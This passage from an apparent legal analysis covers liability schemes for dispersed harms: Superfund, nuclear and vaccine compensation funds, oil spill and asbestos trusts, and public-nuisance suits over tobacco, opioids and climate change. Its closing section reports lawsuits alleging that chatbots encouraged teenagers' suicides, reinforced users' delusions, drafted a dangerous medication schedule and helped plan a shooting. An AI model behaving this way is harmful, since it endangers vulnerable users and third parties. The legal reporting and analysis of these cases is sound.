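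Deterrence is a weak defence of retroactive liability, because a rule passed in 1980 could not make anyone more careful in 1960. Dixon and his colleagues noted that liability for future disposal would be enough for deterrence. The better defence is that the government has to clean up the land, and if the remaining contributors do not cover the orphan share, taxpayers who contributed no waste will. The contributors saved money by using a cheap dump, and they are the most likely to have records of what went into it. They also have a reason to keep the cost of the work down.

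A tax on the chemical industry would spread the orphan share more widely. Helms disliked that too, since careful companies would pay for sites they had never used. But the tax would cost each of them a little, whereas joint and several liability can make a firm with 5 percent of the waste pay for the whole clean-up, which is 20 times its share. A company responsible for half of a site would pay at most twice its share.

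## Liability caps, compulsory insurance and common funds

Superfund's joint and several liability works only while at least one liable company still has money. Legislatures dealing with nuclear accidents, vaccine injuries and oil spills could not count on that, because one accident or a wave of lawsuits might cost more than a company was worth. They made each industry provide money in advance, as workers' compensation laws had done by requiring insurance, and in return usually limited what it could owe.

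### The Price-Anderson Act

In the 1950s American utilities hesitated to build nuclear plants because a severe accident could ruin them. Insurers had no accident record to base premiums on, but they formed a pool and offered $60 million of cover. They had never offered any other industry more than $15 million.

*The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021) describes how Congress added to nuclear companies' private insurance in 1957. The government promised up to $500 million for damages beyond what that insurance covered. The combined $560 million was also a cap on liability, so the companies owed victims nothing more.

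In 1975 Congress began replacing the government's promise with a charge on the industry. If an accident cost more than the private insurance covered, the owners of all large reactors would have to pay up to $5 million for each one. When the 80th of these reactors received its licence in November 1982, the charges could raise $400 million. Together with $160 million of insurance, that matched the old cap, and the government no longer had to cover large reactors.

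The arrangement now provides much more money. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives these amounts:

| Source of money | Amount |
|---|---|
| Private insurance for the site of the accident | $500 million |
| Charge on each of 95 reactors, up to $158.0 million | $15.0 billion |
| Possible 5 percent surcharge on that charge | about $0.75 billion |
| Cap for one accident | about $16.3 billion |

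If an accident caused $3 billion of damage, the site's insurance would pay the first $500 million, and the owners of the 95 reactors would divide the other $2.5 billion equally, at about $26 million per reactor. A company with ten reactors would owe $263 million even if none of its plants was involved. Owners pay at most $24.7 million per reactor in a year, so collecting the full charge after a very large accident would take more than six years.

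After a severe release of radiation, the companies and their insurers have to give up most of their legal defences. A claimant then has to prove that they were injured and that the release caused the injury, but not that anyone was careless. Proving the cause is still hard for someone who develops cancer years later, because statistics can show that radiation raises the risk of cancer but not that it caused a particular case.

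In *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978), the Supreme Court upheld the cap. It thought the guaranteed money and the waiver of defences were a reasonable substitute for the claims victims had lost, much as Justice Pitney had reasoned about workers' compensation.

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 was the system's largest test so far. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, insurers advanced living expenses to families who left the area. Insurers paid about $71 million in total, of which $42 million went to claimants and $29 million to expenses. Claimants therefore received 59 percent, before paying any lawyers of their own. Shavell cites estimates that claimants in ordinary accident suits receive half or less. No American nuclear accident has yet cost more than the site's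 own insurance covered.

### Is the cap a subsidy?

Critics call the cap a subsidy because it spares nuclear companies the cost of the worst accidents. Damages to the public from the 2011 Fukushima disaster, in which three Japanese reactors released radiation, have exceeded $90 billion. For a similar American accident, the cap would be $47.8 billion, because the charge applies once for each damaged reactor. Congress would then have to decide whether to pay the rest. Supporters say that victims can rely on this money and would probably receive it sooner than through ordinary lawsuits.

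The size of the subsidy depends on how much a company would pay without the act. A company that owned one reactor would go bankrupt long before paying $16.3 billion, so the cap saves it little beyond what bankruptcy would. The cap is worth more to a large utility, or to a wealthy supplier that victims might otherwise sue. The charge on other owners raises the money available well above the firm's own assets, which are A in the formula from the first section.

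Estimates of how much the Price-Anderson liability cap subsidizes nuclear power vary widely because nobody knows how likely the worst accidents are. Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, put the subsidy at about $22 million per reactor per year. Heyes and Liston-Heyes reworked the calculation in 1998 and got about $2.3 million, and the Congressional Budget Office estimated $600,000 in 2008.

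The subsidy is easier to see for reactors below 100 megawatts, which do not share in the industry charge. Under the rules in force in 2025, they needed at most $74 million of insurance, and the government would pay further damages up to a total of $560 million. One company has designed a plant with up to six 77-megawatt reactors in a single pool of water, and one such policy would cover them all. The government's authority to cover new reactors under the act now runs until the end of 2065.

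### One party to sue

Most other countries with nuclear plants use *channelling*, a rule that directs all claims for an accident to one party, here the plant's operator. Under the Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963, the operator is strictly liable and must carry insurance, and countries may cap what it owes. Victims cannot sue the supplier of a faulty valve, even if the supplier was negligent. The operator can recover its costs from the supplier only if their contract allows it.

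American law reaches a similar result through insurance. Victims may sue a supplier, but the operator's policy covers anyone who contributed to the accident, except the federal government. Insurers favour this because they can commit all their money to one policy instead of reserving some for every contractor. Victims also benefit because they do not have to work out which of dozens of firms was at fault.

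Channelling also protects suppliers that may deserve blame. Thousands of people sued General Electric, Toshiba and Hitachi over the Fukushima reactors, and a Tokyo court dismissed the suit in 2016 because only the operator, Tepco, could be liable. Japan had not capped Tepco's liability, but the company had only 120 billion yen of cover for the site, and the government had to finance most of the compensation.

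### Vaccines

By the mid-1980s, American families were filing more than 200 suits a year against makers of the vaccine for diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Two of the three domestic manufacturers stopped selling the vaccine. The third, Lederle, estimated that its possible liability was 200 times its annual sales. Fearing a shortage, Congress passed the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act in 1986.

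According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026), injured people must file a petition against the government before they can sue the manufacturer. A *special master*, an official of the US Court of Federal Claims, decides the petition. Petitioners can sue if they reject the decision, or if they withdraw after 240 days without one. But the act bars most claims over unavoidable side effects. In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), the Supreme Court decided that the act also bars claims that the manufacturer should have designed a safer vaccine.

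A petitioner does not have to prove fault and can show cause in two ways. An official table lists injuries for each vaccine and the period in which they must appear. For example, Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, counts if it begins between 3 and 42 days after a flu vaccination. If an injury meets the table's terms, the law presumes that the vaccine caused it, and the government has to prove otherwise. For any other injury, the petitioner must show that the vaccine more likely than not caused it, using a medical theory, a logical sequence of cause and effect, and suitable timing.

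Manufacturers pay a tax into a trust fund of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine protects against. The fund pays for medical care, lost earnings, and pain and suffering, plus $250,000 for a death. It also pays petitioners' lawyers, usually even when the petitioners lose, and the lawyers may not charge their clients anything more.

*Data & Statistics* (2026), from HRSA, the federal agency that runs the vaccine injury compensation programme, counts 30,096 petitions by August 2026. Special masters and judges had decided 26,670 of them and compensated almost exactly half of those. About 60 percent of compensated cases ended in settlements in which the government did not accept that the vaccine had caused the injury. Of the petitions filed from 2006 to 2024, 11,050 succeeded, about two for every million doses distributed.

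By then the fund had paid $5.67 billion, of which petitioners received $5.02 billion, or 89 percent. That share leaves out the salaries of special masters and government lawyers, which Congress funds separately, but it is still far higher than in litigation. The annual share fell from 91 percent in fiscal year 2015 to 69 percent in 2025. The legal cost per case rose over the same period, while the average award fell from about $402,000 to $138,000, probably because more claims now come from adults with milder injuries.

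Cases also take two to three years on average, and the law allows only eight special masters for more than 3,400 pending petitions.

COVID-19 vaccines come under a separate scheme that requires a higher standard of proof, does not involve a court and does not pay for lawyers. HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026) shows that officials had decided 8,004 claims under that scheme by June 2026 and found 149 eligible, fewer than 2 percent.

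The health secretary can also change the injury table by regulation, which gives him considerable power. After the test cases failed, special masters dismissed more than 4,300 petitions in fiscal years 2011 and 2012, most of which claimed that vaccines had caused autism. If the secretary added autism to the table, families could win without evidence of cause, and the change would reopen claims going back eight years. Journalists have speculated that Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the current secretary, might do this, though opponents could challenge it in court.

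The Jerusalem Post's *US health secretary Kennedy launches new push on vaccine injuries* reports that in October 2026 his department began a wider effort to document suspected injuries. In January the government had stopped recommending that all children get several vaccines, including the flu vaccine, but a federal court blocked key parts of that change in March. The vaccine injury table still covered 16 types of vaccine in October.

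### Oil spills

An international convention of 1969 directed claims for tanker spills to the shipowner, who is strictly liable up to a limit that rises with the size of the ship and must carry insurance. If that does not cover the damage, the International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds pay more. Companies that receive over 150,000 tonnes of oil a year by sea finance these funds in proportion to the amount they receive, so the oil industry shares the cost with the shipowners. Claimants such as fishermen and hotel owners must prove their loss and that the oil caused it. Most settle with the fund without going to court, which keeps legal costs down.

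The limit can still leave victims without full compensation. After the tanker *Prestige* sank off Spain in 2002, the system had only about €172 million available, and claims were so large that the fund at first paid 15 percent of each accepted loss.

The United States has its own system under the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. A tax on each barrel of oil finances a trust fund, which pays for clean-ups and unpaid claims and can recover the money from the polluter. The act caps the polluter's liability for damages, but the cap does not apply if the polluter was grossly negligent or broke a federal safety rule. When the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in 2010, the cap was $75 million. BP waived the cap and promised $20 billion for claims.

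### Japan's sulphur levy

Japan set up its scheme in 1973, the year after the Yokkaichi judgment. People with asthma, bronchitis or emphysema could claim compensation if they had lived or worked long enough in a district the government had designated as polluted. They did not have to name a polluter or prove that smoke had caused their own illness. Smokestack owners across the country paid 80 percent of the cost through a levy on their sulphur emissions, with much higher rates in the designated districts. A tax on vehicles covered the rest. A local board decided each case, so patients did not need lawyers. Around 100,000 people were receiving benefits by the mid-1980s.

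Each year's levy had to cover that year's benefits. If benefits cost 100 billion yen and companies emitted a billion cubic metres of sulphur oxides, the average rate would be 100 yen per cubic metre. If emissions then halved while the number of patients stayed the same, the rate would double. A company therefore gained by cutting its emissions faster than others, but companies with low emissions increasingly paid for illnesses that older pollution had caused. Industry objected, and in 1988 the government stopped admitting new patients because sulphur pollution had fallen so far. Residents who blamed car exhaust for new cases of asthma had to return to the courts.

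### Asbestos trusts

American asbestos funds began in bankruptcy court, after the harm had occurred. Johns-Manville, the country's largest asbestos manufacturer, filed for bankruptcy in 1982. Under its reorganisation plan, a trust funded with cash, insurance money and company shares took over all present and future asbestos claims, and nobody could sue the surviving company over them. Congress wrote this arrangement into bankruptcy law in 1994, and by 2011 the GAO counted 60 such trusts with almost $37 billion in assets.

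A claimant sends the trust medical records and evidence of exposure to the company's products. The trust assigns the disease a standard value and pays a percentage of that value, based on how many future claims it expects. Under rules adopted in 2002, the Manville trust valued a typical mesothelioma claim at $350,000 and paid 5 percent, or $17,500. Most claimants apply to several trusts.

Carroll and colleagues (2005), in RAND's *Asbestos Litigation*, estimated that claimants had received 42 cents of every dollar that companies and insurers spent on asbestos suits. Trusts lose less to overhead, and the Manville trust limits lawyers' fees to a quarter of each payment. But a claimant who keeps three quarters of a $17,500 payment has recovered very little of the loss. The trusts have too little money because companies did not set it aside while they were selling asbestos.

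### Making oil producers able to pay

Texas provides the best evidence on what happens when firms have to show in advance that they can pay. Small oil and gas producers could abandon leaking wells, declare bankruptcy and leave the state to plug the wells. In the early 2000s the state began requiring producers to buy a bond, usually for $25,000 to $250,000 depending on how many wells they had. The company that issues the bond pays if the producer does not, so it charges risky producers more or refuses them.

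Judson Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, studied what followed. About 6 percent of producers, mostly small firms with poor environmental records, left the industry almost immediately. Among those that remained, the smallest 80 percent cut oil production by about 4 percent on average, while the largest did not. Small producers also got much better at protecting groundwater. Larger firms with better records took over most of the lost production, and the rest had come from wells whose costs, including pollution, probably exceeded the value of their output.

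Shavell's theory predicts this when a rule raises A for firms with few assets. It also fits with Akey and Appel's finding that plants polluted more after *Bestfoods* protected their parent companies. However, an abandoned well is a common and fairly predictable cost, so issuers could judge which producers were risky, whereas nuclear insurers have almost no accidents to learn from.

### Shared costs and careful firms

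The main objection to common funds is that they weaken each firm's reason to take care. A precaution that prevented the $3 billion nuclear accident would save the industry $2.5 billion in charges but save the owner of one reactor only $26 million. The German accident insurance associations had the same problem.

After a serious accident, the owner would still lose its reactor and have to clean up the site. At Three Mile Island the clean-up cost about $973 million, almost 14 times what insurers paid on liability claims. Nuclear insurers also adjust premiums for each reactor's operating record. They put about three quarters of the premium in a reserve and refund what remains after ten years. But the refund depends on claims across the industry, so a careful owner receives only a small part of the savings from its care.

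Some schemes charge a polluter more based on its conduct or emissions. Under the American oil law, a grossly negligent company loses its liability cap, and Japan's levy rose with each company's emissions. The vaccine tax, however, is the same for safer and riskier vaccines. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting in *Bruesewitz*, warned that without design-defect suits nobody would make manufacturers improve their designs, though the FDA still has to approve each vaccine. Proposals for AI raise similar questions. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) suggests vaccine and nuclear funds as models, and *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) would shield certified developers from suits over customers' misuse.

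Sharing costs can also make firms watch one another. After Three Mile Island, the nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends teams to inspect members' plants and reports poor results to their chief executives. Joseph Rees (1994) called his study of it *Hostages of Each Other*, because one company's accident could bring costs and stricter regulation to all of them. The arrangement suits an industry with a few dozen sites, whose owners know one another and cannot easily hide a badly run plant.

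## Public lawsuits over harms spread thinly

Nuclear and vaccine funds pay people whose injuries are serious enough to claim for. They don't help a million customers who each lose $30, or a city that needs more ambulances because a drug company misled doctors. Few customers will sue over $30, and American courts have usually refused to let governments charge wrongdoers for the cost of public services. In *City of Flagstaff v. Atchison, Topeka & Santa Fe Railway* (1983), a federal appeals court refused to make a railway reimburse an Arizona city for evacuating residents after tank cars of liquefied gas derailed. The judges thought taxpayers should bear such costs unless a legislature decided otherwise.

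To address these gaps, lawyers have used class actions, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, and lawsuits brought by the government.

### Class actions

If a firm overcharges a million customers by $30 each, a class action for all of them might cost $3 million and could recover $30 million. In the formula from the first section, the class action raises p, the chance that the firm has to pay, from zero.

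American federal rules have allowed class actions in their present form since 1966. If the class wants damages, a judge must first find that the questions its members share outweigh the questions that differ between them. The result then binds every member who has not opted out.

That condition is much easier to meet for identical small losses than for illnesses. In *Amchem Products v. Windsor* (1997), the Supreme Court rejected a class settlement of asbestos claims because the members had been exposed to different products for different periods and some were not yet ill. A year earlier, an appeals court had broken up a nationwide class of nicotine-dependent smokers.

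Companies can also use their contracts to block class actions. A California couple complained that AT&T had charged them $30.22 in sales tax on phones it advertised as free. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), the Supreme Court enforced a clause that required customers to bring claims individually in private arbitration.

Even successful class actions compensate few victims. In 2019 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, studied settlements that required people to send in a claim form. In the median case, 9 percent of those who received a notice sent one in. A settlement can still deter the company if it has to pay a fixed sum, but not if it gets back the unclaimed money.

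### Public nuisance

A *public nuisance* is an unreasonable interference with a right common to the public. The idea comes from English criminal law, which the Crown used against people who blocked roads or fouled rivers. A government can ask a court to stop the interference or make the defendant pay to undo it (*abatement*). Private people can sue only if they suffered a different kind of harm from the rest of the public.

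Suppose a builder dumps rubble on a highway. Each driver loses ten minutes, which is not worth a lawsuit. But the city can make the builder pay to clear the road, and it doesn't have to prove any driver's loss. A driver who crashes into the rubble can bring her own claim.

Governments have tried to apply public nuisance law to dangerous products because under it they do not have to trace a product to each victim, and a victim's own carelessness is no defence. But the traditional rule protects only rights that belong to the public as a whole, like the use of a road, and many people's separate rights not to be injured do not add up to a public right. Many courts also require the defendant to have controlled the source of the harm while it was doing damage, and a manufacturer gives up control when it sells the product.

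### Tobacco

Smokers filed about 800 suits against cigarette companies between 1954 and 1994 without collecting any damages. Juries tended to think that the plaintiffs had chosen to smoke. In 1994 Mississippi sued for what it had spent treating smokers through Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes, so the plaintiff was no longer someone who had chosen to smoke. Other states followed with a mixture of claims, including public nuisance, consumer fraud and conspiracy.

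The tobacco companies settled before any appeals court could rule on most of the states' legal theories. A federal judge had already dismissed Texas's public nuisance claim. Mississippi, Florida, Texas and Minnesota settled separately for about $40 billion over 25 years. In November 1998 the other 46 states accepted the Master Settlement Agreement, which promised them about $206 billion over the same period. The companies also agreed to stop using billboards and cartoon characters in their advertising.

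The annual payments depend on how many cigarettes the companies sell after the settlement, so they work like a sales tax. The companies raised their wholesale price by 45 cents a pack as soon as they signed. People who still smoked paid most of the cost, while the shareholders who had profited in the decades when the companies denied the danger paid relatively little. But higher prices also discourage smoking. The share of high school students who smoked fell from 36 percent in 1997 to 22 percent in 2003, although states were also raising cigarette taxes and running campaigns against smoking.

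The agreement did not specify how the states should spend the money. The GAO found that from 2000 to 2005 the states allocated about 30 percent to health care, 23 percent to budget shortfalls and less than 4 percent to tobacco control. Several states sold investors the rights to future payments.

### Lead paint in two states

Victims of lead paint could seldom show whose pigment was in their walls, and only Wisconsin let them use a form of market-share liability. Rhode Island sued the pigment makers for public nuisance in 1999. In 2006 a jury found three of them liable, and the state estimated that cleaning up the affected houses would cost $2.4 billion. The state's Supreme Court overturned the verdict in 2008. It held that a child's right not to be poisoned at home is an individual right, even if many children share it, and that the companies no longer controlled the paint when it hurt people.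 In the court's view, the law already provided a remedy against landlords who let paint decay.

Ten cities and counties in California argued more narrowly that the companies were liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes when they knew it poisoned children, not simply for selling it. Under this theory, a company did not need to control the paint at the time of the injury, because the wrong was promoting it. A judge ordered three companies to pay $1.15 billion into a clean-up fund. In 2017 an appeals court upheld their liability but limited it to houses built before 1951, because it found too little evidence of such promotion after that. The trial court recalculated the sum at $409 million, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019.

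The California approach gives a company a reason not to hide a danger, but it accepts a weak link between an advertisement and the paint on a particular wall. A painter in 1935 might have chosen lead paint without seeing any advertisement, or after seeing one from a company that was not a defendant.

### Opioids

Thousands of American cities, counties and states sued over the opioid epidemic. They accused drug makers of understating how addictive their painkillers were, and distributors and pharmacies of filling orders that should have made them suspicious. Many of the suits claimed public nuisance and sought the cost of treatment, policing and care for addicts' children.

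Oklahoma sued Johnson & Johnson under nuisance law over its marketing of opioids and won $465 million at trial in 2019. The state's Supreme Court reversed the judgment in 2021 because it did not think nuisance law covered the marketing of a lawful product. The judges feared that a manufacturer could otherwise be liable forever for how people used its goods. They also noted that the company had sold only about 3 percent of the state's prescription opioids and no longer controlled the pills once they were sold.

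In Ohio, a federal judge ordered three pharmacy chains to pay two counties $650.6 million. The Ohio Supreme Court removed the legal basis for that order in 2024, when it decided that the state's product liability statute had abolished public nuisance claims over the sale of products.

By then most of the large companies had settled. Three distributors and Johnson & Johnson agreed to pay up to $26 billion. CVS, Walgreens and Walmart together agreed to pay about $14 billion, and other manufacturers several billion more. A plan for Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin, adds about $7.4 billion from the company and its owners, the Sackler family. The total is over $50 billion, most of it to be paid over many years.

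Companies could have had good reason to pay so much even though two state supreme courts rejected the theory behind the suits. Suppose a company worth $40 billion faces 3,000 suits for $20 million each, with a one in four chance that the courts accept the theory behind all of them. Losing would cost $60 billion, but the company could pay at most $40 billion. By the formula from the first section, its expected payment is 0.25 × $40 billion, or $10 billion, and its managers might pay more than that to remove the risk of bankruptcy. The settlements are therefore weak evidence of whether the theory was right.

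States took more care with the opioid settlement money than they had with tobacco money. Under the $26 billion agreement, they must spend at least 85 percent of what they receive on dealing with the epidemic. That category is broad, and in 2023 the *New York Times* reported that some local governments had bought police cars with the money.

### The farmer and the power company

Climate change has more contributors than any harm in the earlier sections, and lawsuits over it are the newest test of how the law handles harms with many causes. Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a farmer and mountain guide, owns a house in Huaraz, Peru, below a lake fed by a melting glacier. In 2015 he sued the German power company RWE in Germany. He estimated that RWE had produced 0.38 percent of industrial greenhouse gas emissions, and asked it to pay the same share of the cost of protecting his property, or roughly €17,000.

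The first court dismissed the suit because nobody could trace a particular effect of climate change to a particular emitter. The appeals court in Hamm disagreed, according to Columbia Law School's *What Lliuya v. RWE Means for Climate Change Loss and Damage Claims*. It reasoned that if Lliuya's allegations were true, RWE's emissions were a necessary condition of the danger, even though others had contributed. RWE argued that its share was too small to matter, but the judges compared it with other emitters' shares instead of with the total. RWE was large by that measure, since one study ranked it 42nd in the world. The judges also held that a company of its size could have known since the mid-1960s that burning coal would help melt glaciers.

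RWE had permits for its power stations, but the court did not think a permit obliged a third party to tolerate damage to his property. *Haftung für globale Emissionen* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2025), a research note for the German parliament, reports that appeal courts in Munich and Stuttgart had taken the opposite view and dismissed climate suits because the companies had broken no law.

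Lliuya still lost, in May 2025. German law required a serious and imminent threat, and the court's experts put the chance of a flood reaching his house at 1 percent over 30 years. His own experts wanted to multiply that risk by two to four to allow for further warming, but the court said it would still be below 5 percent. Because the claim failed on this point, the judges never examined evidence on whether RWE's emissions had endangered the house. The judges did not allow a further appeal, and their remarks on cause do not bind other German courts.

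Paying by share is easier to justify here than it was in the DES cases, because every emitter's carbon dioxide mixes in the same atmosphere and adds to the warming. But the claim against any one emitter is small. Lliuya spent almost ten years in court over €17,000, and even a victory would have left him to find the other 99.62 percent of the money elsewhere. RWE (2025) raised the opposite concern about this approach, warning that people anywhere in the world could sue any German company.

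### Boulder and the climate superfund laws

American cities and states have sued for much larger sums. The city and county of Boulder, Colorado, sued ExxonMobil and the Canadian company Suncor in 2018 over the costs of wildfires, floods, droughts and heat waves. The plaintiffs claim public nuisance, trespass and consumer fraud, among other things, and accuse the companies of selling fossil fuels while concealing the fuels' effects on the climate. The Colorado Supreme Court voted five to two in May 2025 to let the case proceed. More than 30 similar cases are pending, and none has reached trial.

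The companies argue that federal law rules out state claims over emissions that cross state and national borders. Legal Planet, a blog by environmental law scholars, supports Boulder's side. It points both to clauses in the Clean Air Act that preserve state law and to *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), in which the US Supreme Court allowed a state award of punitive damages against a nuclear company although federal regulators controlled nuclear safety. Courts have split on the question. A federal appeals court threw out New York City's suit in 2021, while Hawaii's Supreme Court allowed Honolulu's in 2023.

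The US Supreme Court heard Boulder's case on 5 October 2026 and had not decided it by early December. Roll Call's *State climate suits face skeptical Supreme Court* (2026) described a majority as doubtful of Boulder's position, but Jouvenal (2026), in *Supreme Court grapples with case on holding Big Oil liable*, reported sharp questions for both sides. The justices had also asked whether they could hear the case before Colorado's courts had finished with it. If they decide they can't, Boulder's suit continues. A broad ruling for the companies could end all the climate suits, and Alejandro Camacho, one of the blog's contributors, thinks its reasoning might extend to other diffuse harms that cross borders.

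Vermont and New York passed laws in 2024 that make large fossil fuel companies pay for adapting to climate change in proportion to the emissions from the fuel they extracted or refined. New York set its total at $75 billion. A company responsible for 4 percent of the covered companies' combined emissions would owe $3 billion, and no one would have to prove fault or link its oil to a particular flood. Because the covered companies split the whole $75 billion, they also pay for the emissions of companies too small to be covered.

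Two federal judges have now blocked New York's law. On 31 August 2026, Judge Brenda Sannes sided with 22 Republican attorneys general and industry groups, and held that the Clean Air Act and the federal government's power over foreign affairs preempt the law. *Climate Superfund law Faces Federal Setback* (Jones, 2026) reports that Judge Kevin Castel reached the same conclusion in a separate federal suit on 23 September and permanently barred the state from enforcing the law. Neither ruling depended on whether the state's climate costs were real. The federal government is also suing to overturn Vermont's law.

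### Guns and stolen data

Congress has sometimes closed this route. Starting in 1998, more than 30 American cities and counties sued gun makers and dealers for the cost of shootings, many of them claiming public nuisance. In 2005 Congress passed the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, which bars most suits against the industry over crimes that other people commit with its guns. The act still allows claims for defective guns, and claims against a company that knowingly broke a law on selling or marketing them.

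Families of victims of the 2012 Sandy Hook school shooting used the marketing exception against Remington, whose insurers settled for $73 million in 2022. But the exception is narrow. In 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously dismissed Mexico's suit accusing American gun makers of helping traffickers, because the allegations did not show that the companies had taken part in illegal sales.

Victims of data breaches face a different obstacle. Federal courts hear only people who have suffered a concrete injury, a requirement called *standing*. The credit bureau TransUnion wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. It sent reports on 1,853 of them to lenders and other businesses, and a car dealer refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez because of his report. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that only those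 1,853 could claim damages. The other 6,332 could not, because a risk of harm that never came about was not enough.

Someone whose password has been stolen but not yet used is in a similar position. Lower courts disagree about such cases, and some accept the claim if the data has appeared for sale online. If a thief uses the password, the victim may have been in several breaches and be unable to tell which company leaked it.

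Governments can fill part of this gap because they do not need to prove each person's loss. In 2017, hackers took the records of about 147 million people from the credit bureau Equifax. Equifax settled jointly with federal agencies, states and class-action plaintiffs, agreeing to pay consumers up to $425 million, or about $2.89 per person. The settlement offered $125 to people who already had credit monitoring, but so many applied that most received only a few dollars.

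### Who decides

The main objection to these suits is that they make policy without a legislature. Tobacco is the best example. In 1997 the companies and the states agreed on a national deal that needed an act of Congress, but the Senate let the bill die in June 1998. Five months later the states and the companies put much of the deal into a private contract, including what amounted to a national cigarette tax that no legislator had voted for. Arbitrators awarded $8.2 billion to the private lawyers who represented just three of the states.

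Law360's *Oil Cos. Insist High Court Must End Colo. Climate Suit* reports that ExxonMobil and Suncor make the same complaint about Boulder's suit, arguing that juries would end up deciding energy policy. Boulder answers that the companies want judges to throw out claims that no legislature has abolished.

The objection is stronger against some suits than others. A government that sues over deception is enforcing an existing rule, and the company could have complied by telling the truth. Much of the tobacco and opioid litigation was of this kind, as is part of Boulder's case. A government that sues over the lawful sale of a product most people use is asking a judge to weigh the product's benefits against its harms after hearing only from the parties. Legislatures can also overrule the courts, as Congress did with lawsuits against the gun industry.

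New York's elected legislature passed a climate law, but two judges struck it down because they said the decision belonged to the federal government. Congress has not required oil companies to pay for climate damage, so New York's taxpayers will bear the cost for now.

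## AI harms traced to a known system

Lliuya knew what threatened his house, but he could attribute less than half a percent of the threat to RWE. People who believe a chatbot harmed them usually have better evidence, because they know which company ran it and a written record of the conversations often survives. In many of these cases someone has died, so the loss is large enough to justify a lawsuit.

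A *developer* builds an AI model, and a *deployer* uses it with customers or the public. OpenAI does both with ChatGPT, so its users don't have to figure out which firm to sue. Users who sue still have to prove that the company was careless or the chatbot defective, and that this caused the harm.

### Garcia, Raine and the ChatGPT suits

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, which developed the app, and Google, which she accused of helping.

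In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, a federal trial judge, refused to dismiss most of the mother's claims. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* quotes Conway's order, which treated the app as a product where the claims arose "from defects in the Character A.I. app rather than ideas or expressions". Under this test, a parent can sue over an app's failure to check its users' ages, but not over the ideas a character expressed. Defects and ideas are hard to separate when a character's words caused the harm. Conway reasoned that the alleged design defects had made the harmful conversations possible.

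The ruling is a weak precedent. At that stage Conway had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, and no appeals court reviewed her decision. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the case. No jury decided whether the app was defective or had caused Setzer's death. Eric Goldman, a law professor, wrote in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early victories like Garcia's might give plaintiffs false hope or encourage enough suits to extinguish the AI industry.

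Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, killed himself in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August in *Raine v. OpenAI*, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him and that the company had cut short its safety testing to release its GPT-4o model sooner. OpenAI replied that Adam had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. The terms-of-use argument resembles the contributory negligence defence that railways once used, although in California a victim's own fault now only reduces the damages. The argument that ChatGPT urged him to seek help may not help OpenAI much, because if its software could detect the danger that often, a jury may ask why it did not end the conversations.

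In February 2026 a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate 12 suits against OpenAI so that one court could handle their shared questions. According to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts. Lawyers filed four more suits in October and expected them to join the others. No judge in the coordinated cases has yet ruled on whether GPT-4o is defective.

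In one suit, the parents of a woman with epilepsy say that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that kept her alive. A federal suit concerns a man who killed his mother and then himself after ChatGPT allegedly supported his delusions. According to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026), the judge refused to dismiss that case or pause it while state courts dealt with related claims.

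A widow alleges that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed her husband. OpenAI argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Claims like hers are harder to win, because a criminal's decision stands between the chatbot and the injury.

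### Free speech, Section 230 and products

Companies sued over what a chatbot wrote can invoke the constitutional protection of free speech, which a maker of bottles cannot. The Free Speech Center reports that Judge Conway was "not prepared" to treat Character.AI's output as speech at that stage, though she let the company assert its users' right to receive it. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, criticised this part of the ruling in *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025). If other courts do treat a chatbot's output as speech, it will be much harder for people harmed by dangerous advice to win, as the readers of the mushroom encyclopedia found. Plaintiffs could still sue over design flaws such as missing age checks.

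The other defence is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which protects online platforms from liability for content that other people provide. A chatbot's answer comes from the company's own model, so the defence fits it less well than it fits a user's post. Justice Neil Gorsuch made a similar point during a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, but the Court decided that case without ruling on the question. A company could still argue that its model was only summarising other people's writing. The companies in *Garcia* relied on free speech instead, so that case did not test the defence.

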